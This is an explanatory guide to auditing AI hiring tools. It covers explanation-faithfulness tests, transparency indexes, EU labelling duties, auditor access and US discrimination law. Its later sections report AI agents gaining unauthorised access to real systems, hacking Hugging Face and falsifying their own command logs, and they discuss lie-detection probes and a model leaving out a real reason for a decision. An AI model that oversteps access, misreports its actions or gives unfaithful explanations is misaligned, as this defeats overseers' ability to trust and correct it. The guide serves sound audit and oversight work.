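An explanation of a decision is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that produced the decision. An auditor who can rerun the tool can test this by changing a named factor and checking whether the decision changes.

Suppose the employer tells a rejected applicant that she had too little sales experience. Her CV shows two years in sales and a 14-month career break. The tool gave her 62 points, and the cut-off is 70. The auditor submits four versions of her CV:

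| Sales experience | Career break | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14 months | 62 | Reject |
| 4 years | 14 months | 64 | Reject |
| 2 years | None | 73 | Recommend |
| 4 years | None | 75 | Recommend |

Doubling her experience adds two points, while removing the career break adds 11 and changes the result. The employer's explanation named a minor factor and left out the decisive one. If she believed it, she might spend two more years in sales, apply again and get the same result. The explanation would also hide possible adverse impact if more women than men take career breaks.

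The auditor needs some controls before drawing this conclusion. As in a paired test, the auditor should resubmit the original CV unaltered, because a gain of two points means little if the score for the same CV varies by three. The dates on each version must also stay consistent, so two more years in sales have to replace something, perhaps an earlier warehouse job, and removing that job could lower the score. The auditor should therefore make each change in more than one way.

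An explanation can be faithful even if changing the factor it names doesn't change the decision. Suppose a tool rejects anyone with less than three years' experience and anyone without a driving licence. An applicant who fails both requirements will still be rejected if the auditor corrects only one, although both reasons are real. The auditor can instead change both factors together, or reduce the experience of applicants the tool recommended. If nearly all of them are still recommended, experience probably has little influence.

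To judge the employer's explanations in general, the auditor could take 100 applicants who were told they were rejected for "too little sales experience". The auditor would increase each applicant's experience and then, separately, change a randomly chosen factor that the explanation didn't name. If more experience reverses 18 rejections and the random changes reverse 15, the explanations are little better than guesses. This could happen if the vendor gives everyone the factor that matters most on average as the reason, since that may not be the factor that decided a particular case.

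Explanations written by a language model particularly need this test, because a model can write a convincing reason that didn't affect its decision. It can also leave out a reason that did, as Claude 4 Sonnet did in Karvonen and Marks's test.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known scored list of disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company discloses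 its five largest sources of licensed training data. Another, which no company met, is whether it measured and disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model.

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient answer. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports and received seven, then compiled reports on six more companies from public information. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

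| Company | Score out of 100, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
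| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline. The four new companies all scored below the average, and the nine companies scored in both years dropped by only about five or six points. The researchers also replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter, leaving only nine unchanged. Disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

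The project also produced some evidence on how hard disclosures are to find. For the six companies without reports of their own, the researchers searched by hand and ran an AI agent. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight. If specialists overlook that much, an ordinary customer will probably overlook even more.

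#### Does the Index reward publishing over truth?

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI objected in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the first edition measured how well a company documented a commercial product. They called the Index mostly a "pay-to-win game", in which companies could gain points by hiring people to write about every item on the list. They noted that GPT-4 received half the points for methods and basic model facts, although in their view OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built GPT-4. They also complained that the Index marked the open model BLOOM-Z as not naming the owner of its computers, although the linked research paper named the owner. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they had an interest in its score.

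A developer can earn a point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index for a written statement whether or not it is accurate. IBM reported that its model cost about $10 million to build, for example, and an auditor would need the company's accounts to confirm that. Statements must also be explicit. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) explains that a developer must name the owner of its hardware to score that point, even if it considers the answer obvious. This rule lets other people repeat the scoring, but it favours companies that write more.

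The 2025 results suggest that effort on the report matters. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for the others. The gap was much smaller, at 4.6 points against 3.5, on six indicators that depended on something already public, such as a change log or the model itself. However, a company's report can contain useful facts that it had never published before, so the larger gap isn't only a reward for paperwork. Most companies also haven't tried very hard to game the scoring, since ten of the 13 scored below 50.

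The Index is therefore good evidence of what companies publish but weak evidence that it is true. An auditor could partly check this by picking ten "yes" answers per company at random and asking for the records behind them. Companies might allow this only if the records stayed confidential.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for providers, which develop AI systems, and for deployers, which use them professionally. The duties apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

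| Situation | Duty | Who must act | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or similar system talks to people | Tell them that it is AI, unless that is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| A system infers emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| A system generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
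| Someone publishes a deepfake | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Someone publishes AI text on a matter of public interest | Disclose this, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The invented employer's tool mostly falls outside these duties, because it only sorts applications. If the employer added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, the first duty would apply immediately. The duty to tell applicants about a high-risk screening tool starts in December 2027.

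Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026 and a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling in June. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties, Ropes & Gray notes. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expects closer scrutiny of companies that don't sign. Signing shows only that a company has made a commitment, so an auditor still needs to check the marks and labels.

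### Do labels appear on generated content?

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using two methods to answer different questions.

The first was a controlled test. On 21 September 2026 they made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them as ordinary posts and checked for labels a day later. Fifteen of the 17 files carried detectable signals of their origin, such as metadata. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%):

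| Platform | Labelled, September 2026 | Earlier test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not tested |

The earlier figures come from a test by Mantzarlis that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. That test used files from only three companies, so comparing the two columns does not reliably show improvement. The newer test also shows how to compare a company's public statements with its conduct. TikTok and YouTube both list C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, among the signals they use to detect AI content, but neither labelled the OpenAI files that carried this metadata.

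For the second method, the researchers collected 10,722 recent posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with some AI-related terms. They examined a random 500 by hand. Among the 400 of these that came from the non-AI searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate in the collected posts could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

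The labelling rate may be lower than in the upload test because people who spread deepfakes can remove the signals first. The platforms also strip most of these signals from files, so a video downloaded from one site and posted on another may arrive without them. In the hand count, the researchers could count only fakes that they recognised, and five posts that they had classed as unclear or genuine carried AI labels.

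These figures don't measure how many people broke the law. The AI Act's deepfake duty applies to whoever uses the AI system to make the content, except individuals acting privately. A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It lists prominent labels as one way to reduce risks but doesn't strictly require them.

#### Whether people notice and understand the labels

Some AI labels are hard to find. In the full collection, 60% of the labels on Instagram were directly visible, and the rest appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. On YouTube, 82% were directly visible, and on TikTok and X, all of them were.

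Viewers who see a label may also draw the wrong conclusion from it. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise user studies in which labels helped people to recognise AI content but sometimes made them doubt true claims. Labels could also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that was unlabelled, which is a serious problem if two-thirds of deepfakes are unlabelled. To test comprehension, testers should therefore show viewers a mix of labelled and unlabelled posts, and ask whether each claim is true as well as whether AI made the picture.

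#### Testing the invisible marks

The provider's duty to mark output is harder to test, because people can't see most marks. Text can be marked with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) explains that ordinary edits weaken this pattern and that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. Article 50 allows for such limits by requiring marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. An auditor therefore can't fail a provider merely because a determined person removed the mark.

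A fairer test would apply the edits that ordinary users make. The auditor could generate 200 texts, have people shorten or reword half of them, and run the detector on all 200 and on 200 texts that people wrote. The report would give the detection rates for edited and unedited texts and the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flagged. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not require anyone to check whether detection works equally well across languages or groups, so the report should give these rates for each language.

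The Act doesn't prescribe a common test of this kind either. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the Act requires neither a shared protocol nor an independent audit of the mark, and a provider can meet the duty with a detector it controls. An outside auditor may then need the provider's permission to run the test.

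## How much access an auditor needs and how evidence is manipulated

An auditor who needs a company's permission to run a test must decide what to ask for. The auditor of the invented employer's tool has five main options:

| What the auditor gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs: "recommend" or "reject" for any CV the auditor submits | Paired tests; changing a factor to check a stated reason |
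| Scores: the number behind each answer | The same tests with more precision; tests at other cut-offs |
| Internal activations: the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer | Checks for substituted answers; detecting lies by language models |
| Training data | Whether the vendor's examples left out a group or copied biased ratings |
| Documents, logs and staff | Governance tests; selection rates for real applicants; whether notices are true |

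Black-box access means that an auditor can see only a system's outputs. Deeper access to the model doesn't make up for missing records. An auditor who could inspect every number inside the tool would still not know whether the reviewer ever reverses a rejection. Submitting invented CVs doesn't reveal the selection rates of real applicants. Calculating those rates requires the employer's logs and data on the applicants' race and sex, which the employer may not have.

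*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access. The evidence comes from the tool's own outputs, so the vendor can't easily dispute it. The same test works on tools built in different ways, still works after the vendor retrains the model, and can cover situations that haven't arisen yet. But outputs can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, the paper compares an audit to a court case. If the law presumes that a tool complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise and needs enough access to do so. If the law presumes that the tool doesn't comply, the vendor has to supply the evidence, and withholding it would hurt only the vendor.

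Companies resist giving access mainly to protect trade secrets, personal data and security. Even black-box access carries some risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train imitations and get around its safeguards. Privacy is a strong reason to guard training data and logs, which contain real people's CVs, but a weak reason to stop an auditor from running invented CVs through the system. A company can also reduce these risks without refusing access, for example by removing names from the logs or having the auditor work on its premises.

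### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit improves when the auditor has more access to the model, more queries or more computing power. They simulated audits with known answers, using a small neural network called a probe as the auditor. The probe learned from examples to answer the audit question, and a larger probe represented more computing power.

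A neural network calculates its answer in successive layers. With the least access, the probe received only the audited model's answer. With more access, it also received the raw score or word probabilities, then the activations of one layer after another, from the one nearest the answer back towards the input. The researchers ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

They set three tasks:

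- **Estimating a fairness gap.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that give yes-or-no answers), each on its own set of 5,000 artificial cases. Five numbers described each case, and one of them was the group. Some classifiers learned to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently. From 4 to 100 queries, the probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' average predictions. It learned on 1,155 classifiers, and the researchers tested it on 253 others.
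- **Detecting substituted answers.** A dishonest developer receives a query but returns the model's response to a different input. A vendor could do this by answering a query about a CV that its tool rejects with the response to a similar CV that it recommends. The researchers chose the nearest input that reversed the answer with about the same confidence, so the false response looked plausible. They used another 1,500 small classifiers.
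- **Detecting lies.** Four open language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model under those instructions got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right.

For the last two tasks, the researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

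| Task | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error, on a scale from 0 to 1) | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with large enough probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Substituted answers (AUROC) | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped | Rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rose by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | Rose by at most 0.035 with the most transcripts | Rose by 0.13 with one layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer |

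The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see outputs mainly needs more of them. Suppose a tool recommends about half the applicants in each group, and the auditor divides n random test applications equally between two groups. The standard error of the measured gap is then about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points with 100 applications and 1 point with 10,000.

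When the probe had only outputs, extra queries did not help it detect substituted answers. A false "yes" is identical to a true one, so the probe did no better than guessing. Activations helped because they came from the wrong input and did not fit the query. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it kept details that later layers had lost. The best combinations of resources did better than the average of 0.69, which is too weak to support an accusation against a vendor.

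In lie detection, 100 transcripts with one layer of activations gave slightly better results (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without activations (0.90), and having both gave 0.98. But the probes mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With the most access and data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others. For two of the models, the probes did no better than chance on lies where the model chose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Training on more transcripts often made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. An auditor who has checked a lie detector on one kind of lie therefore has little reason to trust it on another.

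Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use such results in negotiations. If a company refuses to reveal activations, an auditor who only wants to measure a fairness gap could accept more queries instead. That would be a bad deal for an auditor who suspects the company of substituting answers.

The numbers do not apply to a real hiring tool. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and artificial, with five inputs each, while a screening tool may read several pages of text. The lie detection task used real language models, but its transcripts came from a benchmark. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe and excluded the cost of running queries, which could be the larger expense when a vendor charges for each one. The researchers did not vary access to training data, documents or logs. A low score doesn't prove that a task is impossible, because a better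 probe might score higher with the same resources.

A real auditor may also be able to detect substitution in a way the probe could not. The probe had only the responses the developer supplied, but the auditor of a hiring tool can submit the same CV through the public application form and compare the two answers.

### How evidence misleads

A sample can mislead even if every record in it is genuine. Suppose the tool recommended 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.6. The auditor asks for 200 records. The employer picks 100 men, of whom the tool recommended 42, and 100 women, of whom it recommended 38, so the ratio in the sample is about 0.9. Comparing the overall recommendation rates would not reveal the manipulation, because the rate is 40% both in the sample and among all 2,000 applicants.

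As with the review requests in the governance test, the auditor can prevent this by sampling at random from a complete list that has been checked against another source, such as the application website's confirmation emails.

A list can also be incomplete by accident. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company found this set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An auditor should therefore ask how a company compiled its list, even if there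 is no reason to suspect dishonesty.

The audited tool may also differ from the one used on applicants. A vendor could supply a version retrained for the audit, or the usual model with a lower cut-off score. Before testing, the auditor should record the version, the settings and a hash of the model's file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The auditor can later calculate the hash of the file on the live server and compare it with the recorded one.

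If the vendor won't give access to the file, the auditor can submit the same 500 CVs to the audit version and, through the application form, to the live one. In the earlier paired test, the tool changed its answer on 30 of 500 unaltered CVs by chance, so if the two versions disagree on 100, they are probably not the same.

The auditor should also compare the audit version's results with live logs, for example by running 200 real applications from last month's log through it and checking whether the answers match. A mismatch can reveal a changed cut-off score as well as a changed model. It can also have an innocent cause, such as the employer updating its CV reader after the vendor prepared the audit version.

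Outsiders cannot check some things, such as whether the vendor trained its tool on the auditor's test CVs, but they can ask for a written answer. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". The answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Such answers are only the company's word, but if one proves false, a regulator or court has a specific statement to hold against the company.

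### Limited access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 show how limits on access affect what an auditor can conclude. The reviews were of advanced general-purpose models, but an auditor of a hiring tool could face the same limits.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and let METR read a fuller internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing.

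METR's researchers had started that review before Anthropic agreed to give the organisation broader access, which Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes as similar to an employee's. METR used broader access for a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of that evidence.

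The OpenAI case began in July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could address only seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators also could not query the main model involved.

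According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. METR said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

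The visit was originally planned for two days. The researchers then questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300, which were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either. The agents under investigation had looked for ways to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained a command that differed from the one the agent had run. The falsification was small in scale, but it means auditors should check an AI agent's log against a record the agent cannot change.

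METR also acknowledged a pressure that its terms of access did not cover. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The investigation produced detailed evidence of what the agents did, but it could not establish whether OpenAI's training had caused the behaviour or whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks answering such questions could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

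## From a test result to a decision

In the earlier example, the hypothetical employer's tool recommended 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.78. Suppose they all applied for sales jobs. Whether the employer may keep using the tool depends on the ratio, the threshold, the allowance for chance, the harm a wrong verdict would do, and the plan for an unclear result.

### The choices behind a verdict

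The tool fails at a threshold of 0.8, but if it had recommended one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.80 and it would have passed.

An auditor can allow for chance by calculating a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. If the tool recommended a of n₁ women and b of n₂ men, the interval for the ratio's natural logarithm is:

> ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

The verdict then depends on who has to prove what:

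| Men and women recommended | Ratio | 95% interval | If the auditor must prove a failure | If the employer must prove a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 0.57 to 1.07 | Not proved | Not proved |
| 500 and 390 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.86 | Not proved | Not proved |
| 5,000 and 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 to 0.97 | Not proved | Proved |

In the middle row, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, but the true ratio could still be just above 0.8. Proving that a ratio of 0.78 is below 0.8 would take about 15,000 applicants of each sex. An auditor who insisted on such proof would almost never fail a tool slightly below the threshold. A more practical rule is to fail the tool if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap between the groups is statistically significant, pass it if the whole interval is above 0.8, and call anything else inconclusive.

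The harm from a wrong verdict should determine who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor wrongly passes a tool that rejects people, suitable women lose interviews, whereas wrongly failing it makes the employer pay for an unnecessary repair. That is a reason to require the employer to prove that the tool should pass. The auditor could be more lenient with a tool that only sets the order in which a recruiter reads all the applications.

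An inconclusive result also needs a consequence, or an employer could avoid failing by keeping few records. The audit plan could require the employer to supply more data and, in the meantime, to have recruiters read every application the tool rejects. With about 320 applicants of each sex, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 39%.

### Pass mark, graded opinion or plain findings

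| Form | What the report would state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | "Criterion not met" | One applicant can reverse the verdict |
| Graded opinion | "Met, except that the evidence for sales jobs was insufficient" | Readers must trust the auditor's judgment |
| Plain findings | "50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women; ratio 0.78, interval 0.57 to 1.07" | Nobody has to act on them |

Financial auditors can approve the accounts, approve them with exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they lack evidence. An AI auditor who adopts these four grades should define them before testing, since a client will press for the mildest wording. Whatever form the verdict takes, the report should include the findings so that a reader who prefers a different threshold, such as 0.9, can apply it.

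### What a failed discrimination test means in US law

Failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself make a tool unlawful. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines, a gap small enough to pass the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a gap large enough to fail it may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress amended Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Title VII case proceeds. The applicant must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer can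 then defend the practice as a business necessity by showing that it serves an important and legitimate goal. If that defence succeeds, the applicant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same goal without undue hardship for the employer.

If a hiring tool fails a discrimination test, that result helps the applicant with only the first part of the case. To justify penalising career breaks, for example, the employer would need evidence that people with breaks do the job less well.

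#### Federal retreat and state law

Federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. The White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Executive Order 14281, April 2025) makes it US policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* explains that the order tells agencies to give low priority to this enforcement and asks the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state laws.

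The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that the doctrine forces organisations to adopt race-oriented policies to balance outcomes. The law lets an employer defend an unequal outcome, so it doesn't require balance. But a cautious employer might equalise its numbers to avoid a lawsuit, so the objection has some force.

Three federal actions followed in 2026:

- In July the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule. It will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
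- In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported.
- The EEOC also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The description fits the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

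An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII. States also have their own laws, including California's employment rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer that stopped testing because of the federal order would still face these risks.

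#### Mobley v. Workday

The main US case on whether a vendor can be liable began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

Workday argued that federal employment law did not cover it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The plaintiff alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interviews, and the law does not distinguish between a person and software doing that task. Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The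 employers wouldn't know, so without agent liability it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Workday's tools discriminate.

In June 2026 Lin also let people who live and applied for jobs outside California pursue claims under California law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that Lin allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false and its testing rigorous, and says its tools look only at job qualifications. Looking only at qualifications doesn't answer a disparate impact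 claim, since a qualification can also disadvantage a group.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it. The court has not ruled on these arguments. Any auditor would face the same gaps in the evidence, so the invented employer should log which applicants the tool scored and which features were on at the time, and keep voluntary age data separately.

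### Estimating whether a less discriminatory model exists

An applicant who must prove that a better model exists seldom has the money or data to build one. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) adds that a sound comparison of two models requires held-out data, meaning cases not used to build either model. Otherwise, a vendor or applicant who tries enough models could find one that by chance alone looks fairer on past applicants.

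Cen and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether an alternative exists without training a large model. They measure performance by loss, a penalty for inaccurate predictions, and fairness by the gap between two groups' average predictions. The Pareto frontier is a curve showing the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach at each gap. If the disputed model lies above the frontier, another model could perform as well with a smaller gap.

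Tracing the frontier directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula that lets small models stand in for them. Simplified, it is:

> lowest loss ≈ C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(gap)

N is the model's size, D is the number of training examples, and h is a curve with three more constants. A larger model lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The applicant's expert trains small models with different penalties for unfairness, measures each one's loss and gap, and fits the seven constants. The expert then enters estimates of the disputed model's N and D into the formula. This requires test data and a small sample of the training data, but no access to the disputed model.

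Suppose the disputed model has a gap of 0.11 and a loss of 0.40. Small models with a gap of 0.05 reach a loss of 0.47, and the formula predicts that enlarging them to the disputed model's size would reduce their loss by 0.08. A model of that size could then have a loss of 0.39 with less than half the disputed model's gap, so a less discriminatory alternative probably exists.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial cases, each described by 20 numbers. One set of constants closely, though imperfectly, matched the frontiers of models of several sizes. The researchers varied only model size, not the amount of data, and did not use real hiring records. They state that as few as seven small models could be enough, because there are seven constants, but their simulation used 100 penalty settings with three runs each. Several sets of constants fitted the same results and could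 give different predictions for a large model.

The researchers call the method conservative, because the best models an expert finds are rarely the best possible. An error in the extrapolation could still make it seem that an alternative exists when none does. The researchers acknowledge that courts might not accept the estimate as proof, but suggest that it could support a request for access to the real model.

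*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds a statistical test for limited data. The test starts by assuming that no alternative exists, and requires any alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups. The vendor is much better placed to search for alternatives because it already has the model and the data. An auditor can ask which alternatives the vendor tried and why it rejected them.

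### From a ratio of 0.78 to a repair

The auditor of the invented employer's tool records the result from 200 applicants as inconclusive. As the plan requires, recruiters start reading every rejected sales application, and the employer supplies more records from the same jobs, model version and cut-off score. The tool has now recommended 200 of 400 men and 156 of 400 women. The ratio is still 0.78, but z has risen from 1.6 to 3.1. Testing twice increases the risk of a false alarm, but 3.1 is still significant after a correction for that, so the tool fails.

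To find the cause, the auditor removes career breaks from the rejected CVs and runs them through the tool again. It now recommends 31 more women and 6 more men, which would reduce the gap from 11 points to about 5. The employer argues that a break makes skills outdated, but its sales staff who had breaks sell as much as their colleagues. This comparison covers only people the employer hired, so it doesn't prove that breaks are irrelevant, but the employer has no evidence to justify the penalty.

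Federal law forbids lowering the cut-off for women, so the vendor uses half of the 800 applications to build a version that ignores career breaks. The auditor keeps the other half for testing. Among the 200 women in the test half, the new version recommends 20 whom the old one rejected and rejects 6 whom the old one recommended. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 6.5, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Blinded interviewers had judged 100 people in the test half suitable. The old version rejected 30 of them and the new one rejects 27, so there is no sign that the change made the tool less useful.

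The new version recommends 98 of the 200 men and 92 of the 200 women, a ratio of 0.94. This is an improvement, but the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.15, so the tool does not yet pass. The employer switches to the new version, and recruiters keep reading the rejections until 500 men and 500 women have applied. The tool recommends 245 of the men and 230 of the women. The ratio is still 0.94, but the interval now runs from 0.82 to 1.07, so the tool passes. The auditor also repeats the comparisons by race and by combinations of race and sex, because a repair that helps one group can harm another.

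### What the report must contain

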